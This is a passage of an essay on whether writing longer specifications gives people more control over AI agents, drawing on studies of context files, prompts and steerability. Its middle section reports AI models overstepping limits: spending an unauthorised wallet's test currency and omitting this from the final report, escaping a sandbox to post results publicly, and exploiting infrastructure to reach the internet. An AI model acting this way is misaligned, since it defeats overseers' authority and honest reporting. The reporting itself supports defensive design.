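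One of Khatri's three projects offers a better clue to how both findings could be correct. Its context file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished in roughly a quarter less time. A file may therefore save time if it contains one fact that helps the agent avoid a slow mistake, while a file full of extra procedures adds time because the agent carries them out. The evidence for the saving is weak, because it comes from a handful of tasks and an analysis that Khatri did not plan in advance. Codex showed no such saving, and on another project Claude Code was slower with a file than without one.

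### What passing tests leaves out

Success rates don't measure all the value of a context file, because passing the tests is only part of what a project's owner wants. If a team manages all its Python packages with uv, an agent that installs them some other way may produce code that passes every test and still leave the team with an installation it has to redo. The agents in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues almost never used uv without an instruction to do so, but used it regularly when they had one. On that choice p was close to zero and q was high, so a single line gave the owner a good deal of control that the success rate didn't measure.

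Such preferences can disappear when a benchmark is built. Gloaguen and colleagues edited the tests for 25 of their 138 new tasks because they considered those tests too specific. In one case they removed a requirement that an error message contain particular words. That makes comparisons between agents fairer, but a company whose support staff search for those words would count a message without them as a failure. The study also didn't measure whether the code was secure or efficient. It concludes that context files are useful for specifying non-standard practices, and that they should contain only what the agent could not learn from the existing documentation.

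The reply succeeds for instructions of that kind, where the principal wants something unusual and the agent complies. It is weaker for the rest of a long file. Makers of agents recommend including an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help the agents find the right files any sooner. The instruction about uv takes one line, so it is better evidence for choosing carefully what to specify than for specifying at length.

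### One trial of spec-driven tools

The standing files in these studies differ from the specifications that spec-driven development tools produce for a single task. Böckeler, a software developer for over 20 years, tried three of these tools (Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl) in September 2025. Her account is one practitioner's experience, and its details may be out of date because all three tools were changing quickly.

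When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced a requirements document with 4 user stories (short statements of what a type of user wants) and 16 acceptance criteria. One story required a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", which gives an agent almost no guidance. The document was much longer than her request, but it didn't settle proportionally more choices.

She tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature that depended on a lot of existing code. The agent first researched that code and wrote notes on the existing classes. The notes were correct, but the agent later treated them as a new specification and generated the classes again as duplicates. She also saw the opposite problem, in which an agent complied but still produced the wrong result, because it followed one of the project's general principles so eagerly that it went far beyond what the task needed.

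Tessl generates code directly from a specification, and when Böckeler ran it several times on the same text, it produced different code. Making the specification more specific increased repeatability. This counts in favour of detail, since a principal who gets a different program on each run does not have reliable control over the result. Böckeler often writes a specification before handing work to an agent, and she considers the practice valuable in many situations.

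### Written prohibitions and enforced permissions

Specifications also include prohibitions, for which a compliance rate that would be acceptable for other instructions may be far too low. If an agent obeys a prohibition on 99.9 per cent of the occasions when it might break it, and those occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 occasions is about 63 per cent.

The office manager can write "Do not change the old database", or she can give the agent an account that can read the database but not write to it. The sentence is a written prohibition, which works only if the agent follows it. The account is an enforced permission, so an attempt to delete a table fails whatever the agent has concluded about her wishes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses an incident in which a database and its recovery data were exposed to the same failure. It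 argues that the possible damage depends on what the agent can do, and that "a warning in the prompt removes none of" its abilities.

OpenAI disclosed several cases in 2026 in which its models went beyond what it had authorised. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes one from June. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. It gave the model no funded wallet and did not allow it to spend from any wallet it might find. The model found a wallet, used its test currency to finish the task, and did not mention the spending in its final report. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether it had permission, then decided the spending was acceptable because the wallet's recovery phrase was public and the currency had no real value.

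A more explicit sentence might have changed that decision. But the model had considered whether it had permission and decided on its own, and it could do the same with a longer list of rules. OpenAI responded by adding technical safeguards to stop models from getting live internet access in similar cases.

Agents can also fail to follow written instructions that come from someone other than the principal. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found agents "sometimes violating explicit usage policies" on government sites. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI's agents.

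Enforced limits also fail. Fortune (2026) reports that another internal OpenAI model got around the restrictions of its sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and posted benchmark results to GitHub, despite written instructions to post them to an internal Slack channel. OpenAI says that in July, several models running under reduced safeguards in cybersecurity tests exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to gain internet access. A flawed barrier can give a principal as much misplaced confidence as an instruction that the agent ignores. But she, or someone she trusts, can test a barrier by trying the forbidden action and seeing whether it fails, whereas a successful test of a written prohibition shows only that the agent obeyed it that time.

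Long tasks make both kinds of limit harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, it improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing.

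None of this gives a rate of disobedience that the office manager could apply to her own agent. Several of the models were internal research systems, and The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that OpenAI cautioned that its September disclosures were not meant to show how often misbehaviour occurs. The number of known cases also depends on who is looking for them. OpenAI took about three months to find the wallet incident, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two incidents OpenAI rated "critical" went undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

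Enforcement adds little or nothing to the length of a specification. Setting up a read-only account may take the manager a few minutes and no written instructions, yet it protects the old database better than a page of warnings would. But account permissions are too coarse to control every choice the agent makes. The agent still needs permission to write to the new system, and no account setting will determine which of a customer's two phone numbers it enters there.

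## Which choices people specify and which they leave implicit

Specification effort would indicate control fairly well if people reliably spent it on important choices that the agent would otherwise get wrong. The office manager described the summary report but forgot the old database, where her instructions were needed more. Studies of real specifications give some idea of how common this is.

### What developers put in context files

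Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories. Two of the researchers read a sample of 332 files and recorded which of 16 types of instruction each one contained. They agreed on about 80 per cent of the labels, and a third researcher helped to settle the rest. These are the most common types and some of the rarest:

| Type of instruction | Share of files containing it |
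|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Build and run | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers use these files to make agents functional but include few guardrails to keep the code secure or fast. Their percentages don't show how much developers wrote on each subject, because a file with one line about security counts the same as a file with two pages. The compliance study by Voria and colleagues gives a rough idea of the amount. It evaluated more than 50 times as many instructions about implementation details as about security, although security rules may also be harder for a script to check.

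The rarity of instructions about security and performance in context files doesn't prove that developers neglect them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that developers may deal with both through code review, automated scanners or later changes to the file. If a project's scanner rejects every commit that contains a password, its owner loses little by leaving a rule about passwords out of the context file.

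The researchers also didn't measure stakes, which can't be reliably inferred from an instruction's topic. An instruction to run the payment tests before every commit belongs under "testing" and may prevent an expensive fault, while an instruction under "security" may describe something the agent does anyway.

One of the study's side investigations compared how often agents' commits broke a rule about four-space indentation before and after developers added the rule to the context file. In a repository that used Claude Code, the share of relevant lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8 to 11.0 per cent. In another, which used Copilot, it fell from 20.2 to 7.6 per cent. Two repositories are not enough to establish that the rule caused the change. If it did, the developers gained real control over a choice that matters very little.

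### What models do without being told

An instruction can also add little because the agent would have done the same thing without it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 plausible requirements for each. They took some requirements from prompts that developers had published. For others, they had GPT-4o criticise smaller models' answers or suggest ways a model might fail. Human annotators helped select the final list.

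The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements. They gave these prompts to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and used short programs or a language model to check whether each answer satisfied each requirement. Human reviewers agreed with the language model's results 95.6 per cent of the time.

On average, models satisfied a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for format requirements, such as opening with a summary. Yang and colleagues suggest that training builds in these widely shared preferences.

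The figure was only 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visa rules to someone going abroad, and warn about the weather if it may close a mountain path. Even 22.9 per cent may overstate the models' performance, because the language model that checked the answers was instructed to count a requirement as met wherever it did not apply.

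When the researchers left out requirements that developers had written down, the models still met 65.2 per cent of them by default. This is better evidence of wasted effort than the topics of context files, because it compares behaviour with and without the instruction. The sample is small, though, with 21 requirements from a handful of published prompts.

These defaults may be as rigid as the default of an agent that always keeps inactive customers. Yang and colleagues tested each requirement in only one direction, so their results come closer to measuring how often a developer can safely leave a requirement unstated than to measuring control.

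#### The case for keeping redundant text

Leaving a requirement unstated is less safe than the 41.1 per cent figure suggests. The rate at which a model satisfied a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. A developer who rewrites one part of a prompt may therefore change behaviour that the prompt does not specify.

Changing the model has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Between versions, the success rate on an unstated requirement fell by more than 20 percentage points in 5.9 per cent of cases, almost twice as often as for stated requirements. One update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to write product descriptions that a reader could skim. An instruction that makes no difference with one version may be necessary with a later one, and a developer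 who deleted it as redundant would probably not be told that the default had changed.

Redundant text therefore protects against the effects of updates, and this protection is worth more when the stake is higher. Suppose that stating a requirement halves a 6 per cent risk that an update lowers the agent's success rate on it by 20 percentage points. With a stake of 50, as for the old database in the earlier example, the sentence reduces the expected loss per update by 0.3. With a stake of 1, as for a date format, it reduces it by 0.006. This supports stating consequential choices even when the agent already gets them right, but gives much weaker support for stating everything.

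*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) suggests that running an agent several times and looking for differences often fails to reveal the choices a principal has left open. The study took ten samples from each model for each deliberately underspecified programming task. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of one set of tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. On those tasks, the description permitted several interpretations, but the model picked the same one each time and gave no sign that it had made a choice.

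#### The cost of adding more

Stating every requirement, even redundant ones, can make models follow them less reliably. Yang and colleagues also found that when a prompt stated a single requirement, models satisfied it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average was 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, strict formatting rules make it hard to write a skimmable product description. Performance on other requirements fell for no obvious reason, as when GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 points. The drops in this experiment were far larger than the one that cancelled the gain from the 18 minor instructions in the earlier example.

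These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result does not appear to have been replicated on models released in 2026. Newer models can probably handle more requirements at once, so the 19-point figure is probably out of date. Extra detail can still do harm, however. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 programming problems that at least two models failed with the original description but solved when researchers made it vaguer or removed part of it. No model that solved one of these problems with the original description failed it after the change. These problems are exceptions, but they show that a detail meant to help can mislead a model.

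### Writing for an AI and writing for a colleague

Most people have more practice delegating to other people than to AI, so it is useful to know what they change when they write for an AI. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to choose a project that would take a few months. Each then spent up to 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and up to 20 minutes writing one for an AI system. Because each person's two documents describe the same project, they can be compared directly. The researchers varied which version came first and interviewed the participants afterwards.

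Participants' specifications averaged 346 words for an AI and 175 for a colleague. Every participant specified the AI's outputs in detail. One wrote a sample dialogue for a script-writing assistant, and another required a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of his research. About half told the AI which sources to use, and about half set rules for when it had to stop and report. When writing for a colleague, participants focused on why the project mattered and what success would look like, and they often asked for the colleague's opinion.

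In the interviews, participants described current AI as following instructions literally and missing their purpose. One expected that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated system that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would work out that the project needed something simple. Another had listed the planning department among the sources for a home renovation. He would not have told a human expert to go there, because he would have hired only someone who already knew to do so.

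In terms of the earlier model, the participants believed that an AI's defaults were worse than a colleague's. Petridis and colleagues did not test that belief, because they did not have an AI or a person carry out any of the projects. Some of the added text probably covered choices that could have been left unstated, as Yang and colleagues found for common formats. A demand for a novelty score is different, because few systems would produce one unasked.

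The doubling in length is also poor evidence of doubled effort, because people can put less thought into a longer specification. Participants had the same time for both documents, and several said they took more trouble to condense their thoughts for a colleague, whose attention was limited, but were happy to give an AI everything they had. One spoke of giving it every file he had ever written.

Some of the extra text reserved choices for later rather than adding detail about the task. One participant found the finality of her list of instructions intimidating and added points at which the AI had to get her approval before continuing. All 16 participants worked at the researchers' institution and had long experience with AI tools, so less experienced people elsewhere might write quite different instructions.

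### Why effort goes to the wrong choices

People may specify some details because they are easier to put into words. "Use four spaces" is a complete instruction, but "write secure code" gives little guidance until someone spells out what security requires in this project. This probably accounts for some of the imbalance in context files. It doesn't explain the office manager's omission. "Keep the old database until I have checked the new one" is as easy to write as a rule about dates, but she left it out because the choice never occurred to her.

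Conditional requirements are especially easy to miss. Only 14.3 per cent of the 21 requirements that Yang and colleagues took from developers' prompts were conditional, while their published totals imply that more than half of the other 39 were. The method explains part of this gap, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to look for requirements that the existing prompts lacked. The comparison still shows that these tasks had conditional requirements to find, and annotators considered many of them important. Conditional requirements were also the kind that models were least likely to meet without being told, so developers on these tasks tended to leave out the requirements that most needed stating to get correct output.

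#### Omissions that leave no trace

The kind of feedback people get may matter more than how hard a choice is to describe. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete specifications for 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, then produced versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, attempted every version in each of four harnesses (the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools).

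When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share that stayed within the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. The 73.0-point drop measures how much the missing text had contributed to compliance rather than how often agents disobeyed. In some versions the agents had never received the constraint, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools whose use would break it.

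People are more likely to notice that they left the goal unclear than that they left out a constraint. When the goal is unclear, the agent doesn't finish the job, so the person adds a sentence to the specification. An agent that is missing a constraint still finishes the job, and the person may never learn that anything went wrong. People who revise their instructions whenever they see a failure will therefore end up with long instructions that address visible failures.

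The history of context files is consistent with this. Of the 100 later commits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, 66 added instructions and fewer than 20 removed any. The changes typically came a day or more apart, which the researchers take as a sign that developers write down new requirements as they come across them in ordinary work. A requirement that nobody has come across yet, such as what to do when two customers share an e-mail address, would stay out of the file until its absence caused a problem that someone noticed.

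#### Two older ideas about misplaced effort

C. Northcote Parkinson gave a more cynical account in his law of triviality (1957). In his satire, a finance committee approves a nuclear reactor within minutes because hardly anyone understands it, then argues at length about a bicycle shed, on which everyone has an opinion. He concluded that a committee spends less time on an item as its cost rises.

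Parkinson's law of triviality describes groups whose members want to be seen to contribute, such as a team that debates the layout of a report but approves the data migration without discussion. A manager who gives an agent detailed instructions about the layout and few about the migration resembles that team, but if she works alone, she has no such audience. The law also predicts that people put less effort into a choice as its stakes increase. The studies here cannot confirm this, because none recorded both the time people spent on each choice and its stakes. They support the weaker claim that people often write instructions the model did not need.

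In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), the economist Jean Tirole treats working out what might go wrong as an effort that the parties choose to make. A buyer who fails to foresee a problem may have to renegotiate later, when the seller can demand a high price for the change, so she looks for problems beforehand. Some of that effort only protects her share of the gains without increasing the total, so the contract can end up more complete than would be best for the two parties together.

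That reason has little force for an AI agent, which does not raise its price when the manager changes her mind. The comparison between thinking now and correcting later still applies, and it favours spending an hour thinking about what the agent may delete, but not about column headings. Tirole's argument therefore gives a reason to specify less about some choices, but not about all of them.

### Choosing what to write down

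The simplest remedy is to name the thing the agent should act on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 families of tasks from routine software operations, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The agents worked without asking permission for individual actions.

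When the instruction gave a unique target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects, the rate was 8.6 per cent. Making the intended action less clear had a smaller effect, reducing the rate from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. The rate for vague targets is low partly because the agent had no sure way to know which object the researchers meant, but it still shows how much a few words can matter. An office manager with two old databases gains more from typing the name of the right one than from writing several pages about the new one.

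For longer prompts, Yang and colleagues automated the choice of which requirements to state. Their search procedure tries several combinations of stated and unstated requirements. For each combination, it measures how well the model satisfies every requirement, stated or not, and it uses the results to choose the next combination. They also modified an existing prompt-rewriting tool so that it received the same feedback on each requirement.

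In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, the two methods improved accuracy by 4.8 per cent on average. The method with switches also shortened prompts by about 43 per cent. For product descriptions, it raised accuracy from 83.5 to 92.2 per cent and halved the prompt length. OpenAI's general-purpose tool for improving prompts made the travel prompts about four times as long, but accuracy stayed at roughly 80 per cent. This is some of the clearest evidence that the length of a specification can change greatly without changing what it achieves.

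The search maximises average accuracy, which gives every requirement the same weight. The procedure would therefore trade one failure for another even when a missing visa warning may ruin a traveller's whole trip and an unwanted special character does no harm. A principal could fix this by weighting each requirement by its stake, as the earlier model does. The other limitation is harder to fix. The method starts with a list of requirements and a test for each, so she can use it to decide which known choices to mention, but not to find choices she has never thought of.

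### Agents that ask questions

An agent that asks about gaps in its instructions could alert the user to choices she left implicit. This improves control only if the agent asks about consequential choices, and the evidence so far suggests that agents are more likely to ask when they are confused than when a choice is dangerous.

Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but hardly responded to the possible damage. Claude Code running Haiku 4.5, which asked more than any other combination, did so in 42.0 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and 47.1 per cent when it would affect a shared or live system. Across all the agents, they went ahead and acted in 65.5 per cent of runs in the first case and 64.0 per cent in the second. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("which of these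 three?"), while a large potential loss is a reason for caution that does not point to any particular missing fact.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5 per cent in another. The models tested were fairly small, apart from DeepSeek V4, which asked in under 2 per cent of runs, so larger ones may behave differently.

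The results from *AM-Bench*, which tested newer models, support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues estimated what would happen if every agent that asked for information received a complete answer. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the same system's average outcome on the fully specified task. The estimate suggests that answers would allow agents to complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most constraint violations. A likely reason is that an agent gets stuck without a goal, which gives it something to ask about, but can finish a task without knowing about a prohibition.

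Training can improve how agents ask questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to question a user before a separate agent began work on a software problem. They rewarded the model for asking about information that tends to help agents succeed, provided that a typical user could answer. For example, "What internal error-handling logic failed?" may be an important question, but the person reporting the fault rarely knows the answer. The agent solved 36.8 per cent of the problems with either the small model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

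The user in this experiment was another language model that had the complete description of the problem, which most people giving an agent a task don't have. Success meant passing the project's tests, so training taught the agent to ask about what affects correctness. It would not learn to ask whether to delete an old database unless a test depended on the answer.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also claim that the information people most often omit differs from the information that helps agents most, which would be direct evidence of misdirected effort. But their table and text disagree. In the table, details of the error were missing from 65 per cent of poorly specified problems and the expected behaviour from 33 per cent, while in the text the two figures are swapped. Error details had the strongest association with success, so if the table is right, people most often left out the most useful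 information, contrary to the claim. The estimates are also too uncertain to rank the types of information with confidence.

The number of questions an agent asks, like the number of instructions a person gives, is a poor guide to their value. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's success on one set of programming tasks by 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started with the highest success rate, gained nothing. On a different set of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18 per cent of its attempts but gained more per question than any other model on any set. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask before answering. It asked questions for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of cases. Both results concern whether a question was needed to do the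 task, and do not measure how much the principal had at stake.

A principal can cover a whole class of consequential choices, including ones she has not foreseen, with one line such as "Ask me before you delete anything or change who can see it". This works only if the agent complies and recognises when it is about to delete something. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that the harness require confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions, and that the operating system block the most dangerous ones until someone approves them, whether or not the agent asks.

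## Predicting what an instruction will produce

A principal can choose well between two wordings only if she can foresee what each will make the agent do. In the earlier example, the office manager's two wordings of her rule about payment histories had expected losses of 15 and 2.5. If she cannot tell which is better and picks one at random, her expected loss is 8.75. Knowing which is better would reduce that loss by 6.25.

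To control the agent, the manager needs to predict how its actions would change if she wrote something different. If it would archive every inactive customer whatever she wrote, she could predict its behavior perfectly without controlling it. She can sometimes do without a prediction if she can look at several results and keep the one she likes.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) lists three things that people writing prompts struggle to foresee: what the model can do, how to tell it what they want, and what output to expect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this "gulf of envisioning" as a core design problem.

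### What a model can produce and what a user can get

A disappointing result may mean that the model could not do better, or that the user could not get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

Here r is how much the user values an output, and h is the output she gets. X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set that the model can produce, and r\* is the highest value in a set. The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. If the best imaginable customer database is worth 100 to a manager, the best one the agent could build is worth 90, and the one she gets is worth 60, the producibility gap is 10 and the steerability gap is 30. A more capable agent might close the first gap and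 leave the second unchanged.

A small steerability gap does not prove control either. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model that can make only one output is perfectly steerable, but Chin and colleagues would call that output a foregone conclusion. Vafa and colleagues created a milder case by restricting the random seeds of one image model. A seed sets an image's random starting point, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. With fewer seeds, people could steer the model more accurately, but it could produce fewer different images.

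Measuring the steerability gap normally requires knowing what a user wants. The researchers avoided this problem by giving participants a goal image that the model had already generated from a caption, so the producibility gap was zero. Participants saw the image but not the caption, and had five attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts for the same model. The study covered ten image models, 554 goal images and 277 participants, and other people judged the results.

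The judges rated 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory and would have been "very satisfied" with only 10 per cent. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This rate ranged from 51 to 74 per cent across the models.

Poor descriptions only partly explain this. The judges also thought that 54 per cent of first prompts and 62 per cent of fifth prompts described the goal image better than the image the model had produced from them. Many participants had written a reasonable description, but the model made something else from it. Their effort had improved the text, and the failure came afterwards, when the model acted on it.

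### Rewriting and choosing

Participants improved more from their first attempt to their best than from their first to their last. On an automated measure of similarity to the goal, the best image scored 23 per cent higher than the first on average. To find out how much of this came from learning, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 of the first prompts, without the goal or the resulting images, and asked for more detailed variations. With as many rewrites as the participants had made, GPT-4o achieved 52 per cent of their improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87 per cent.

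The best of several attempts will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything, because each attempt is another chance at a good result. Much of what looked like skilled refinement could therefore have come from having more images to choose from. The other 48 per cent suggests that participants' revisions contained some information about the goal.

In a second experiment, 500 participants used an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Everyone began with a written prompt. One group then rewrote it as before, while the others chose in each round between their current image and two variations of it. For some of them, the size of the variations was random. For the rest, a program trained on simulated users chose the size in each round, but it had no access to the goal. The goals were either ordinary pictures or patterned tiles, which are hard to describe.

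| Method after the first prompt | Gain in similarity, ordinary pictures | Gain in similarity, tiles | Last image better than first (pictures / tiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 | 54.7% / 56.2% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 | 62.0% / 66.8% |
| Choosing among trained suggestions | 0.053 | 0.072 | 74.2% / 70.7% |

Choosing among trained suggestions produced more than twice the gain of rewriting. The estimates for rewriting are imprecise, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the three methods rank in the same order for both kinds of goal.

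The participants needed to communicate at most about 6.3 bits over four rounds, because choosing one of three images conveys at most about 1.6 bits. A rewritten 50-word prompt can convey far more, but that helps little if the writer cannot foresee what the words will produce. With each choice, the participant gave the model information about the goal that they could see was true.

In the experiment, every method used a written prompt to produce the first image. The comparison covers only what people did next, so it does not show that writing is useless.

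### Evidence from headlines, and evidence for prompting

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sixty-two participants saw a news headline and a version that the model had rewritten in a particular style. They had five attempts to get the model to produce that version again, and their instructions could not include any word the model had added. Judges were very satisfied with about 17 per cent of the results. In 47 per cent of cases, they considered the last attempt closer to the target than the first, which is no better than chance.

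One participant's instructions grew from 40 words to 104 over the five attempts. The goal was a headline announcing a "critical analysis" of Michael Gandolfini's "artistic evolution". The first attempt produced a "critical examination" of the "artistic evolution" of Gandolfini's heir. The fifth added his first name but dropped both phrases. The ban on new words makes this test harder than ordinary work, where a principal who knows the words she wants can supply them.

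Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence on the other side in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, to the more capable DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user. Everyone tried at least ten times to reproduce a picture. People with DALL-E 3 came closer than those with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51 per cent of that improvement. The other 49 per cent depended on how people had adapted their prompts after seeing DALL-E 3's results. Wording therefore matters, and people can learn which wording works if they see a result after every attempt.

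The hidden rewriting removed 58 per cent of the improvement. Blind rewriting produced gains in the other study, even though both studies used a language model that usually added detail. The results probably differ because Vafa and colleagues counted only the best of several rewrites, while Jahani and colleagues scored the average image from each prompt. Detail that the user did not supply can help if someone selects the best results, but without that selection it made the images worse on average in the hidden-rewriting experiment.

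Jahani and colleagues also offer a formula that connects effort to quality:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality Q rises with the model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and her effort x, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the last. If each unit of effort is a burden of size k, measured on the same scale as quality, she stops when another unit would add less than k to quality. The paper claims that a better model leads her to put in more effort, but under this formula that is true only when k is fairly large. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, a user whose model has a capacity of 0.5 puts in 3.2 units of effort and reaches a quality of 0.80. With a capacity of 1, she puts in 2.3 units and reaches 0.90. So even if more effort always raises quality, a user with a better model can put in less effort and get a better result.

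### How much of this applies to agents

The image models in the steerability study all date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably follow descriptions more closely, so the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of their failure rate. The advantage of choosing over rewriting may also have shrunk.

Images are also harder to describe than most office tasks. "Keep the old database" takes four words, and pictures would not make it clearer. Choosing did work better than rewriting for ordinary pictures as well as for tiles, and the headlines show that poor steerability isn't limited to images. Still, the result probably applies most to matters of judgement, such as the tone of a letter to customers, and least to choices that a principal can state exactly.

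A third difference is that participants had their goal in front of them, whereas the office manager may still be working out what she wants. In that case, she has no fixed goal to compare the result with. Writing could help her more than the experiment suggests, because it may clarify her goal. Seeing options could help in the same way. If the agent shows her three ways to merge the records of a married couple who share an e-mail address, she learns that the problem exists. But the options may also shape what she wants, and they can only help with choices that somebody has thought to display.

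People can compare two pictures at a glance, but they can't tell that quickly whether a database is missing 400 customers. Choosing among several of an agent's results therefore works only as well as the principal can evaluate finished work, and a plan she approves beforehand only describes the result. The manager's closest equivalent to choosing an image is to test each rule on a copy of the data and look at a few of the merged records.

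### Predicting where a model will succeed

Earlier researchers mostly studied whether people could tell which questions a model would answer correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 types of task. They then trained a program to imitate how people changed their minds and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models.

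GPT-4 fitted best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who demands 99 per cent confidence. The researchers say this is because a few good answers from a strong model make people too confident about the rest. The differences at 99 per cent were small, though (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model), and they come from a simulation of people's beliefs.

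Their reasoning holds whatever the size of the effect. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will trust it with single-variable ones, and may end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first, even though the second model is more capable. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

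Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, using 15 wordings for each. Models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so people's sense of difficulty partly predicted errors. But even the easiest questions were seldom free of errors. A user might see a model add 50-digit numbers and then fail at 3,913 plus 92. Newer models were less sensitive to wording overall, but some wordings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones. A principal who tests wordings only on hard cases could therefore choose one that causes more errors on easy cases. The tests went no further than GPT-4, and these models' trouble with simple sums is weak evidence about agents in 2026.

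### Predicting what an agent will do

More recent work has begun to test whether people can predict the effect of an instruction, which is different from predicting success. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted how strongly a chatbot would show traits such as empathy under a system prompt, the standing instructions for its behaviour. The researchers compared these predictions with activity inside the model that they associate with each trait. The two were positively correlated for all 15 traits they could analyse, but people overestimated desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The activity measured inside the model may not match what the chatbot does in conversation.

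People who are new to agents seem to have less basis for predicting what an instruction will produce. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a small study of first-time users, participants worked out how an agent behaved from what it had just done, because it gave them few clues beforehand. Many felt that their first prompt was high-stakes and had to be right, even though that was when they knew least about how their wording would affect the result.

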